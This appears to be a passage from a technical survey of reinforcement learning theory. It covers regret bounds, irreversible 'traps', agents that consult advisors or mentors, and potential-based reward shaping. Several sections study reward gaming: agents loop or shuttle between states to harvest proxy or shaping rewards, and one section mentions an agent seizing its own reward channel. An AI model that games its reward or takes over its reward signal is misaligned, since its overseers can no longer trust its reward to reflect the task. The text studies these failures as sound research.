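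Much of this is slack in the proof. The lower bound applies only when there are at least 10 actions. With 10 actions instead of 4, the upper bound falls below T after about 12 billion steps, when the lower bound is only about 73,000. The true worst-case regret at that point is somewhere between 73,000 and 12 billion. Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest. But UCRL2's slow start is partly real, because it uses the wide confidence sets to choose its actions. After trying every action in every state a thousand times, it still plans for environments that look little like the one it is in.

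Jaksch and colleagues also give a bound that grows only with log T. It depends on the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best, and it becomes useless when the gap is tiny.

### Faster rates, with and without resets

Azar and colleagues improved the rate for an easier problem, in which each episode lasts a known number of steps H before the agent returns to a starting state. Their algorithm, UCBVI, is also optimistic, but it adds a bonus to the reward instead of searching through a set of models. The bonus allows for error in a single number, the expected value of the next state, whereas UCRL2 allows for error in a whole transition distribution, which has S entries. This difference saves a factor of √S in the regret bound. In the simple version, the bonus is 7HL/√N, where L is a logarithmic term and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state,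 so rarely tried actions get a larger bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries them more.

A refined version bases the bonus on how much the value of the next state varies. Over an episode, these variances sum to at most the variance of the total return, which reduces the regret bound by a further factor of √H. When T ≥ H³S³A and SA ≥ H, the bound is of order √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

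A better rate doesn't always mean a smaller bound at realistic lengths. For the refined version Azar and colleagues prove that the regret over K episodes is at most

30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^(3/2)√(KL).

With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 20 and δ = 0.1, this bound falls below the trivial bound only after about 590 billion steps, far later than UCRL2's bound does. Nearly all of the delay comes from the second term, which hardly grows with K and is not included in the rate √(HSAT).

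The burn-in cost is the number of steps before the best rate applies, and much recent work has gone into reducing it. Zhang and colleagues eliminated it for episodic learning, up to logarithmic factors. Their rate is √(SAH³K), or HK if that is smaller. The power of H is higher than in UCBVI because they let the transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next, which multiplies the number of probabilities to learn by H. Replacing S with HS and T with HK in UCBVI's √(HSAT) gives √(SAH³K).

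*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithmic factors, which were the last gap between the upper and lower bounds, and traces them to optimism. UCBVI makes its bonuses large enough that the value estimates are almost never too low, in any state at any time, and this safety margin multiplies the regret by a factor that grows with log K. The paper's algorithm lets the margin shrink as an action is tried more often. Its estimates are then sometimes too low, and the proof mainly has to show that these errors don't spread far. For sufficiently large K, the expected regret is of order √(H³SAK), with no logarithm, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

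For learning without resets, theorists have replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the bias span, which is the largest difference in total long-run reward between two starting states for an optimal agent. In a corridor of 100 cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, from which the agent returns to the start, the diameter is 99 but the bias span is only 0.99, because even the worst start delays the next reward by just one trip. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first tractable algorithm with the optimal regret rate of √(span·SAT), and the algorithm doesn't need the span as an input. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) kept this rate and greatly reduced the burn-in, the number of steps needed before the rate holds. In deterministic environments, its algorithm's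 regret hardly grows with T.

The last column of the table sets S to 10, A to 4, and D, the span or H to 20, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Source | Order of regret | Steps before the best rate applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | Jaksch and colleagues | DS√(AT) | Never reaches it |
| No resets | Boone and Zhang | √(span·SAT) | About 10⁶⁵ |
| No resets | Zamir and colleagues | √(span·SAT) | 1.6 million |
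| Episodes, fixed transitions | Azar and colleagues | √(HSAT) | 32 million |
| Episodes, changing transitions | Zhang and colleagues | √(H³SAK) | None |
| Episodes, changing transitions | Zamir and colleagues | √(H³SAK), no logarithm | "Sufficiently large" K |

All of these results are for the tabular setting, in which the agent learns about each state separately. A system that takes camera images as input has far too many possible states for any of them to apply directly.

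### Traps

Every guarantee in the table also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Resets ensure this for UCBVI, since a mistake can reduce reward only until the episode ends, and the finite diameter ensures it for UCRL2.

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) shows what happens otherwise with an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. The two possible worlds differ only in which action is the good one.

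Say the agent takes the first action with probability p. It has no evidence about which world it is in, so p must be the same in both. If the first action is the good one, the agent's expected regret over the next T steps is (1 − p)T. If the second is the good one, it is pT. The two add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds the expected regret is at least T/2. Better exploration can't lower this bound, because the agent gets its first evidence only after it has chosen. Adding a third action that lets the agent wait doesn't help either, since waiting forever earns nothing.

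If the bad state had an exit that took 20 steps to reach on average, the same mistake would add about 20 to the regret, and a few such mistakes would hardly matter in a long run. As the exit becomes harder to find, D grows, and so does the UCRL2 bound. With no exit, D is infinite and the theorem gives no limit on regret. Optimism makes this problem worse because the agent assumes an untried action is as good as it could possibly be. It will therefore eventually try every action within reach, including one that leads to a state it can't leave.

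UCRL2 can also fail when some states are impossible to reach under any policy, even though such states are harmless. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm keeps assuming that an unreachable state pays the maximum reward and that every other state leads to it with some tiny probability. It can therefore keep searching for that state and never recognise the optimal policy. The corridor with the flag has this problem if the designer includes flag positions on the left among the states but always hangs the flag on the right. Jaksch and colleagues describe a fix that treats transitions as impossible until the agent has observed them and adds extra exploration. Methods based on the bias span handle unreachable states more directly, but traps remain a problem because the agent must still be able to get from any state it can keep revisiting to any other such state.

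Some theorists avoid the assumption by changing the definition of regret. Zamir, Zurek and Chen also study γ-regret, which compares the agent at each step with an optimal agent placed in the same state, and they note that it can stay sublinear without any assumption about getting from one state to another. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent chooses Hell. It loses 0.9 at that step. From then on, even an optimal agent in its position would earn nothing, so its γ-regret stays at 0.9, while its ordinary regret grows by 1 at every step. Plaut and colleagues object that such a definition permits catastrophic errors as long as the agent does its best afterwards. They add that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

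### Agents that can ask for help

An agent can avoid the trap if someone who knows the environment can advise it. The question is then how much advice it needs and how good the advisor must be.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works with learning theory, gave one of the first answers in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). In this setting, the agent can either act or delegate to an advisor, who acts in its place. The agent sees the rewards and starts with a finite list of N possible environments, one of which is the true one. It knows how the advisor would behave in each.

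The advisor only has to be "sane", which Kosoy defines with two conditions. The first limits how much value the advisor's actions can lose, where value is discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ and so always lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for more, and the loss from most mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. A wrong step in the corridor, for example, only delays the next reward. The loss from entering Hell stays close to 1 as γ increases, and a sane advisor never takes an action whose loss stays large like this. The second condition is that in every situation the advisor takes some nearly optimal action with probability greater than a fixed ε.

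Given these assumptions, Kosoy proves that some policy has regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) in every environment on the list. This corresponds to a total regret of order n^(3/4) over a run of about n steps, which is worse than √n but still sublinear, and it holds despite traps. At this rate, halving the average loss requires a horizon 16 times as long.

The proof uses Thompson sampling. At regular intervals, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best actions for it. Before acting, it checks a candidate action against every environment it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action in one of them, the action might be fatal, and the agent delegates unless another acceptable action is available. Each delegation gives the agent information about which environment it is in, because the advisor's choice is more likely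 in some environments than in others. Since the list of environments is finite, the agent needs only a limited amount of information to identify the true one, and this limits how often it delegates. Except in cases whose probability shrinks to zero, the expected number of delegations grows only like the fourth root of the horizon, multiplied by (log N)/ε.

Kosoy also covers "corrupt" states, in which both the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable. An agent that takes over its own reward channel would be in such a state. The same rate holds if the advisor never leads the agent from an uncorrupt state into a corrupt one, and if some nearly optimal action is certain to avoid corruption.

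One proof assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. This assumption still allows traps, because Heaven and Hell are both reachable from the start, although neither is reachable from the other. Michael Cohen, who noticed the assumption, had suspected in a comment on the post that it limited the result to environments without traps.

Kosoy argues that safety guarantees should take the form of regret bounds, and this result shows the appeal. When an environment contains traps, an agent with sublinear regret must almost always avoid them, since a single fatal mistake loses a fixed share of all the reward it could have earned. The same bound covers usefulness, because an agent can't satisfy it by doing nothing. The theorem also states the conditions that safety depends on, so researchers can weaken them one at a time. Kosoy's previous result had a better rate, n^(2/3), and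 let only the advisor see the reward, but it required the advisor's most likely action to always be the optimal one, a condition that the 2017 theorem replaces with sanity.

Kosoy calls the remaining requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". Kosoy ultimately wants to understand how people could use AI to prevent catastrophes, and an advisor who already avoids every catastrophe doesn't need that help. The other demanding assumption is that the true environment is on the agent's list. If it isn't, the check for fatal actions compares the advisor with the wrong possibilities, and the theorem does not rule out the agent confidently taking a fatal action.

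Plaut and colleagues don't assume a list of environments. Their agent can query a mentor at any step. When it does, it sees what the mentor would do in the current state and takes the same action. They measure regret against the mentor, who may not be optimal, by comparing separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. They want both regret and the number of queries to be sublinear in T, with queries becoming rare enough that the agent eventually acts almost entirely alone.

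The main theorem builds on an earlier definition of avoiding catastrophe. The definition assumes that each action at each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. An algorithm avoids catastrophe if it makes a sublinear number of queries and its total shortfall in these probabilities, compared with the mentor's actions in the same states, tends to zero as T grows. The theorem is that every such algorithm also has sublinear regret in any MDP, with no resets and no limit on how harmful a mistake can be.

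Because the agent can't observe the danger, the guarantee must hold for every pattern of danger that satisfies a smoothness condition. An agent that often departed from the mentor in some consequential way would fail under the pattern that makes exactly those departures dangerous. For the same reason, a car can't meet the definition by never moving, which would be useless, because it would fail under a pattern that makes standing still dangerous. The proof chooses patterns that represent reward and the chance of ending up in bad states.

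Plaut and colleagues had already constructed an algorithm that meets the definition, so the theorem is not empty. The algorithm requires local generalization: if the agent applies advice from one state in another, the distribution over next states differs from the one the mentor's own choice would produce by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. The mentor's policy must also come from a class that is simple in a strong sense (finite Littlestone dimension), or in a weaker sense (finite VC dimension) if the environment is random enough that it never concentrates on a single next state.

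Plaut and colleagues call their result the first no-regret guarantee for general MDPs. They discuss two earlier attempts that used outside help. In one, by Maillard and colleagues, the bound can become linear in the worst case. They object that the other, a 2019 paper by Kosoy, relates regret to the discount factor and doesn't show that average regret vanishes over time. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the worst environment in their own definition may depend on T, so both approaches describe a series of problems with ever longer horizons. A bigger difference is that Kosoy's result requires finitely many states and hypotheses, while theirs requires only finitely many actions.

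### What a low-regret learner takes elsewhere

A regret bound for UCRL2 or UCBVI covers only the reward the agent receives, in the environment where it receives it. If that reward is a proxy, regret under the true reward can still be as high as possible, as the shuttle between s0 and s1 showed. We can use UCRL2 to compare how fast the two regrets grow. If the agent starts again after each visit to the goal and gets a bonus of 3 for entering s1, walking to the goal earns 4 every three steps, while stepping back and forth between s0 and s1 earns 3 every two steps, which is more. (Without discounting, the bonus must exceed 2 for the shuttle to earn more, so a bonus of 0.5 is too small.) After dividing the rewards by 3 to fit the required range, we can run UCRL2 on this problem with its full guarantee. Its regret under the proxy grows like √T. Its regret under the true reward grows like T/3,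 because it spends almost all of its time on the shuttle, which earns no true reward, and an algorithm that learned the proxy faster would only settle into the shuttle sooner.

Suppose instead that the reward is correct, but the flag moves to the left-hand end after long training. The agent has never visited states with the flag on the left, so its counts for them are zero and its confidence sets allow almost any rewards and transitions there. UCRL2 therefore has no tendency to follow the flag or to walk right. It explores the mirrored corridor from scratch, guided by the rewards it finds.

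Jaksch and colleagues have a theorem for environments that change without notice, and it works in the same way. They restart the algorithm at increasing intervals, discarding everything it has learned. With ℓ − 1 changes, the regret is at most

65 · ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS √(A log(T/δ)).

This is sublinear if ℓ stays fixed, but only because the agent keeps receiving rewards and learning from them. If a designer stops training and deploys the policy as it is, its behaviour in the mirrored corridor depends on how the system generalises, and a table doesn't generalise at all.

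The mentor result comes closer to the question of learned values, since local generalization concerns how behaviour carries over from one state to another. Its central theorem requires only that the agent receive the mentor's answers, not that it observe rewards, which are used only to measure how well the agent did. The agent learns the mentor's way of acting, including any flaws.

In the flag example, the mentor walks right from the middle of the corridor when the flag hangs on the right, and left when it hangs on the left. An agent that uses the first piece of advice in the second situation is certain to end up in the wrong cell, which is the largest difference between distributions that the definition allows. Local generalization therefore holds only if the agent's representation places the two situations at least 1/L apart. If it does, the agent can recognise the flag's new position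 as unfamiliar and ask the mentor. A representation that records little except the agent's own position would place the two situations close together, and the agent might walk right without asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when states describe only physical orientation. They argue that a sufficiently rich representation would satisfy it, but they don't show that training produces one.

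## Rewards that agree on the best policy but teach differently

In the four-cell corridor, a reward of 1 at the goal has the same optimal policy as a reward of 1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. An agent learns something from its first step with the second reward, but with only the first it learns nothing until it happens to reach the goal. The two rewards are equivalent in theorems about optimal policies. The regret bound for UCRL2 doesn't distinguish them either, because the diameter doesn't depend on rewards. How much the choice between such rewards matters depends on how the agent learns.

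### Shaping as a change of starting point

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it moves the entry for that step by a fraction α of the error

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that potential-based shaping affects this algorithm in the same way as changing the table's initial values. Suppose one learner receives shaped rewards and starts with the table Q₀(s, a), while another receives the ordinary rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, each entry changes by the same amount in both tables.

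The proof goes step by step. Suppose the entries have changed equally so far, so the second table still exceeds the first by Φ(s) in every state. The shaped learner's next error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

and the other learner's is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s') is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal.

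Suppose the corridor's potentials are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, and α = 0.5. When the agent first steps from s1 to s2, the shaped learner's error is 0.4, the extra reward for that step. The other learner's error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5, which is also 0.4. Both raise their entry for stepping right at s1 by 0.2. The shaped learner now has 0.2 for right and 0 for left, and the other has 0.7 and 0.5.

They will behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between entries, because the difference is 0.2 in both tables. Most learners do this. Wiewiora lists the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate; the ε-greedy rule, which occasionally takes a random action instead; and the softmax rule, which chooses actions with higher estimates more often. A learner that chose actions in proportion to their estimates would behave differently. At s1, it would always go right with the first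 table, but only 58% of the time with the second.

The result extends to Sarsa and other methods that learn from the same kind of error. Wiewiora concludes that a designer who stores values in a table should use the potential as the table's initial values instead of changing the rewards. The choice is less clear with continuous states, because a designer can't easily make a neural network start with chosen outputs everywhere.

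The equivalence also explains why a perfect potential can help less than expected. Suppose Φ is the optimal value function, so every optimal step earns a shaped reward of zero and every other step a negative one. If all estimates start at zero, taking the optimal action leaves its estimate at zero, the same as any untried action. The agent has to try the wrong actions too before it can tell them apart. Müller and Kudenko studied this problem on a grid of 25 by 25 cells in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and found that the starting estimates strongly affect how fast the agent converges. The best ones lie slightly below zero. In the corridor, starting estimates of −0.05 work because the first step right raises the estimate for going right and the first step left lowers the estimate for going left.

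If the values are stored in a table, both learners keep their starting entries in states that training never reaches, such as those with the flag on the left. If Q₀ is zero everywhere, neither learner prefers any action in those states, whatever potential the designer chose. In a neural network, updates for one state also change the values of others. Training the network on shaped rewards teaches it Q − Φ instead of Q, and the two functions may generalize differently to new situations.

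### How much shaping can improve a regret bound

The UCRL2 regret bound is the same for two environments that differ only in their rewards, even if one of them gives the maximum reward at every step, so that no agent could have any regret there. Dai and Walter (2019) address this in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* by replacing the diameter in the bound with a quantity that takes rewards into account.

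Consider a trip from s to s'. At each step, charge the agent the difference between the highest possible reward and the reward it received, and let it follow the policy that makes the expected total charge smallest. The maximum expected hitting cost κ is the largest such total over all pairs of states:

κ = max over s, s' of min over π of E[Σ (r_max − rₜ)],

where the sum runs until the agent arrives. No step costs more than r_max, so κ is at most r_max times the diameter. In the corridor with resets, the trip from s0 to s2 takes two steps and pays nothing, so both the diameter and κ are 2. If every step that now pays 0 paid 0.5 instead, the diameter would still be 2 but κ would fall to 1.

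The diameter appears in the proof for UCRL2 only because it limits how much more one state can be worth than another, and Dai and Walter show that κ limits this too. The regret of UCRL2 is therefore at most

34 · max(1, κ) · S √(AT log(T/δ)),

and the algorithm doesn't need to know κ. The new bound can hold even where the diameter is infinite. An agent that can never return to some state loses nothing by this if it can earn the maximum average reward without it.

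Shaping changes κ. Dai and Walter give an example with two states, A and B, where each step gives a reward of 0.89 and 0.90 respectively. In each state, one action stays put and the other switches states with probability 1/20. The best policy is to go to B and stay there, but both actions at A give 0.89, so their immediate rewards don't show which is better. Getting from A to B takes 20 steps on average, and each step adds 0.11 to κ, so κ is 2.2. With a shaping potential of 0 at A and 0.1 at B, and no discounting, trying to move from A gives 0.895 on average, while staying gives 0.89. At B, staying gives 0.90 and trying to move gives 0.895 on average. The better action now has the higher average immediate reward in both states, and κ falls to 2.1.

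They also prove that shaping can lower or raise κ by at most a factor of two, in a large class of MDPs where κ is finite and the best average reward is below the maximum. This is because shaping with any potential leaves the cost of a round trip unchanged. In the example, it lowered the cost of going from A to B by 0.1 and raised the cost of going back by 0.1. If the highest-cost trip costs κ, its round trip costs at least κ, so after shaping one of the two legs must still cost at least κ/2.

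Halving κ halves the bound, so the agent needs about a quarter as many steps for the same guaranteed average loss. That gain is modest compared with what engineers hope for from shaping, probably because UCRL2 already explores methodically. In the 20-cell corridor where any wrong step sends the agent back to the start, an agent that chooses by coin flip takes about two million steps to get through, while one that tries actions methodically takes a few hundred. A greedy Q-learner with γ = 0.99, all estimates starting at zero, and a potential that rises from 1/20 in the first cell to 1 in the last makes at most one mistake per cell and gets through within 230 steps. Shaping can thus save a poor explorer a great deal of time, but a methodical explorer has much less to gain.

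Dai and Walter caution that the bound requires shaped rewards to stay between 0 and r_max, and that a potential chosen without knowledge of the environment may push them outside that range.

### Using a guess to rule out states

Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that engineers rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may be biased. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the designer's guess Ṽ of the optimal value function to guide exploration and leaves the reward unchanged.

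UCBVI's bonus for rarely tried actions is large enough to cover any possible return, up to the episode length H. UCBVI-Shaped instead scales this bonus to the guess Ṽ and caps each state's estimated value at βṼ(s), where β is at least 1. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal somewhere to the right. If the caps on the left are low enough, the agent soon learns that a step left can't be as good as a step right, and it never needs to explore most of the left half.

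Stated informally, their main result splits the regret into two terms. The first grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The second is the usual UCBVI bound, which grows with the square root of that number, but it counts only the states that the guess failed to rule out. If the guess rules out half the maze, the second term counts only the states in the other half.

The central assumption is that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. If the cap βṼ(s) is below the true value of a state on the best route, that route can look worse than another, and more data will not raise the cap. Gupta and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the algorithm learn β as it goes. The analysis also assumes that the reward function is known, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can't be in the same state at two different steps of an episode.

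A designer might get the guess from recordings of other agents. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, study the case where those agents could sense something that the learner can't. In their example, a robot learns to walk down a hallway. When it is unstable, the right size for its next step depends on a disturbance that only the demonstrator can sense. At the start of the hallway, the optimal value for the robot is 5.0 when unstable and 5.5 when stable. Standard estimates from a competent demonstrator's data are 10 for both states, and those from an incompetent demonstrator's data are −23 when unstable and −42 when stable. Used as potentials, the first pair doesn't encourage the robot to become stable, and the second penalises it for doing so. By the shaping theorem, neither pair would change the optimal policy, but either could slow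 learning.

Li and colleagues compute an upper bound instead. They assume that any action the demonstrator didn't take would have earned the highest possible reward and led to the best possible next state, because the data don't show what would have happened. With several datasets, they take the lowest bound for each state. For the robot, this gives bounds of 9.0 and 9.5, which are far too high but differ by the correct amount, 0.5.

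They use these numbers as the potential in a version of Q-learning with exploration bonuses, and also to scale the bonuses and cap the estimates. If rewards are at most 1 and the potential lies between the optimal value and H everywhere, the expected regret after T steps is of order

Σ H⁵ log(SAT)/Δ + Σ H⁶ log(SAT)/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap between the action and the best one. The first sum covers the actions that the potential is good enough to rule out, and the second covers the rest. For episodes of 20 steps, ruling an action out makes its share of the bound 20 times smaller. The bound is loose for small gaps, like other logarithmic bounds.

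In Li and colleagues' simulations, the learner crossed grid worlds with a wind that only the demonstrators could sense. The upper bounds led to lower regret than standard estimates in the three worlds with lava and made no difference in an empty one. The comparison with unshaped learning is less informative because, as they acknowledge, the unshaped algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and their tasks include penalties.

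### A test of equivalent rewards with neural networks

These bounds all apply to tabular reinforcement learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters for a neural network. They used PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts a policy network in small steps, using return estimates from a second network, the critic. They did 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition, and preregistered their conditions, measures and main tests.

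The agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of wall or lava with a single opening blocks the way, and its position changes in every episode. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells and has no memory.

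Both potentials are minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, so they begin at −1 and rise towards 0 as the agent approaches the goal. One uses the straight-line distance and the other the shortest path around walls and lava. A third kind of reward gives a bonus for every increase in the straight-line potential but no penalty for a decrease, which is the same mistake as in the bicycle experiment. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scored each run by the area under its success curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeds from the start and 0 for one that never does.

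| Reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Pay for progress only | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and the goal reward alone, although with the larger view its lead over the goal reward was only just significant (p = 0.0499). The agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. In a sample of these runs, the agent hadn't crossed the line in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the opening and the straight-line potential towards the lava. On the wall task, agents did well without shaping, and the straight-line potential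 made those with the small view significantly worse.

In the 20 runs that rewarded only progress, no agent learned either task. The agents moved in loops, and episodes that ran out of time collected about 11 in extra reward, compared with 2 to 2.5 under the straight-line potential. Moving back and forth between two cells, including the turns, can earn a discounted total of about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

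#### Why equivalent rewards led to more deaths

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths in lava compared with no shaping. During the first 500,000 steps, agents with a 7 by 7 view died in lava in 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%. This comparison was not among the registered tests, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar had derived the effect from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends.

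Since the potential is negative everywhere else, stepping into lava raises it to zero at once. Halfway to the goal, such a step earns about +0.5, while the best ordinary step under the straight-line potential earns about +0.12. This advantage disappears over a whole episode, because the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 1, whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal also earns the task reward. A fully trained agent therefore has no reason to enter the lava, but early in training the agent has not yet learned what it gives up by dying, so the large immediate reward can mislead it.

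#### The reward for standing still

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also split the extra reward into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s').

The first part measures progress. The second is positive whenever the potential is negative, so the agent earns a little at every step, even when it bumps into a wall. It earns more the further it is from the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at its starting distance for all 324 steps collects 3.24 from the second part, before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Over a full episode, discounting makes the totals cancel as the theorem requires, apart from a small remainder at the time limit, but PPO learns from shorter stretches of reward.

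On the wall task with the small view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every run without shaping learned. The reward for standing still seemed to explain this, since episodes that ran out of time in the failed runs collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, which turns that reward into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed in the same way, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole cause, and the full cause remains unknown.

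#### What normalisation does to the guarantee

PPO's updates depend on the error r + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the critic's estimate. If a shaped agent's critic had learned exactly V − Φ, its errors would equal those of an unshaped agent whose critic had learned V, so shaping would have no effect on learning. This is Wiewiora's equivalence for agents with a critic, and it implies that shaping helps or harms only while the critic is wrong. Here V − Φ is hard for the critic to learn, because Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid and the critic sees only a small part of it.

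The identity also requires the scale of the rewards to stay constant. Dividing every reward by a fixed number would be harmless, but the training software divides each one by a running estimate of the rewards' scale, a common way to keep updates stable. Suppose the divisor is 1 when the corridor agent enters s1 and receives 0.45, and has grown to 2 when it steps back. The step back then gives a reward of −0.25 instead of −0.5, or −0.225 after discounting, so the agent has a net gain of 0.225 from a loop that should add up to zero. Real divisors change much more slowly, so the gain from any one loop is tiny, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

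Khabibullaev and Dandekar list normalisation and the limited critic as possible causes of the loops, but they tested neither. They found no sign that shaping helps more when the view is smaller, though their intervals were wide. Because they used only two small tasks and one PPO configuration, their results are stronger evidence that equivalent rewards can train very different agents than they are about which potential to choose.

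### Borrowing the form without the guarantee

GRPO, which many developers use to train language models, also includes normalisation, and at least one group has taken this into account. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The model answers once before using the tool and once afterwards. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first.

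This is an undiscounted difference of potentials, where the potential is the score of the answer the model would give at that point. Feng and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem but call their use of it "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because they normalise the difference across a group of attempts before applying it to whole answers, and because the extra answers only approximate how good the model's position is.

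Their formulas also depart from the theorem in other ways. The potential isn't zero at the end, and they switch this reward off when the tool turns a correct answer into a wrong one, leaving the penalty to the reward for the final answer. If two attempts both end correctly, the one that had the answer before using the tool earns 0 for the tool, while the one that first had a wrong answer earns 2. The bonus therefore gives the model some incentive to reason badly before it crops the image, which a true potential-based reward would not do. Its weight in training is 0.15, against 1 for the final answer. The trained model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar model, but we can't tell from accuracy whether the optimal policies stayed the same.

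### The best reward for a limited learner

If learners respond so differently to equivalent rewards, a designer might stop requiring equivalence and ask which reward makes a particular learner behave best. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg posed this question, which became known as the optimal reward problem, in work from 2009 and 2010. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) reports that the 2009 paper judges a reward by the average fitness it produces over a range of environments, and concludes that the best reward depends on what those environments have in common and on the properties of the learner.

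The problem separates the designer's own reward, which measures how well things turned out, from the reward the agent learns or plans with. The designer's own reward is always among the best to give an agent without limits, but it may not be for a limited agent.

The corridor shows this with agents that know the environment but plan only a few steps ahead. They take the first step of the best plan, choosing at random if several steps are equally good, and then plan again. The table gives their true return under each of three training rewards.

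| Steps planned ahead | Goal reward only | Plus 0.5 per step right | Plus a perfect potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The goal is more than one step from s0 and s1, so an agent that plans one step ahead wanders there. Adding a reward of 0.5 for every step right makes it go straight to the goal. But with the same reward, an agent that plans three steps ahead never reaches the goal. At s2, going right at once earns 1.5, while going left, right and right again earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 1.67. The agent steps left, planning to reach the goal two steps later. Back at s2, it makes the same calculation and steps left again.

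A designer who tuned the reward for the weaker agents would see perfect behaviour and discover the problem only when a more capable agent used the same reward. A perfect potential works for all three agents, but a designer can supply it only after solving the task.

### Shaping how an agent learns

Many useful bonuses depend on the agent's past as well as its present state, such as a reward for visiting a cell for the first time. Lidayan and colleagues handle these by adding everything the agent has observed so far to the state. A policy in this enlarged problem determines what to do after any possible history, so it is a complete method of learning. The best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given how likely each environment is.

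A version of the 1999 theorem holds for this problem. A bonus is certain to leave the best learning methods unchanged if and only if it has the form γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), where φ is any function of the history h. The theorem applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains an agent to be a good learner.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The agent had ten pulls and didn't know which machine was which. At first the outer algorithm produced agents that switched machines too often, so the researchers encouraged them to stick with the first machine that paid out. When they used the number of pulls on that machine as a potential, the agents improved faster and still reached the best strategy. When they used the number itself as a reward, the agents stuck with the first machine that paid out even when it was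 the bad one, and never reached the lowest regret.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy, the theorem requires two more conditions. The potential must have an upper limit and must never fall during training. Then, for any small ε, there is a point after which the potential can rise by no more than ε, and from then on a policy that is best under the shaped reward is within ε of the best true return. The theorem sets no bound on when that point comes, so it could lie beyond the end of a training run. The theorem also covers only the best policy under the shaped reward, which the agent may not find.

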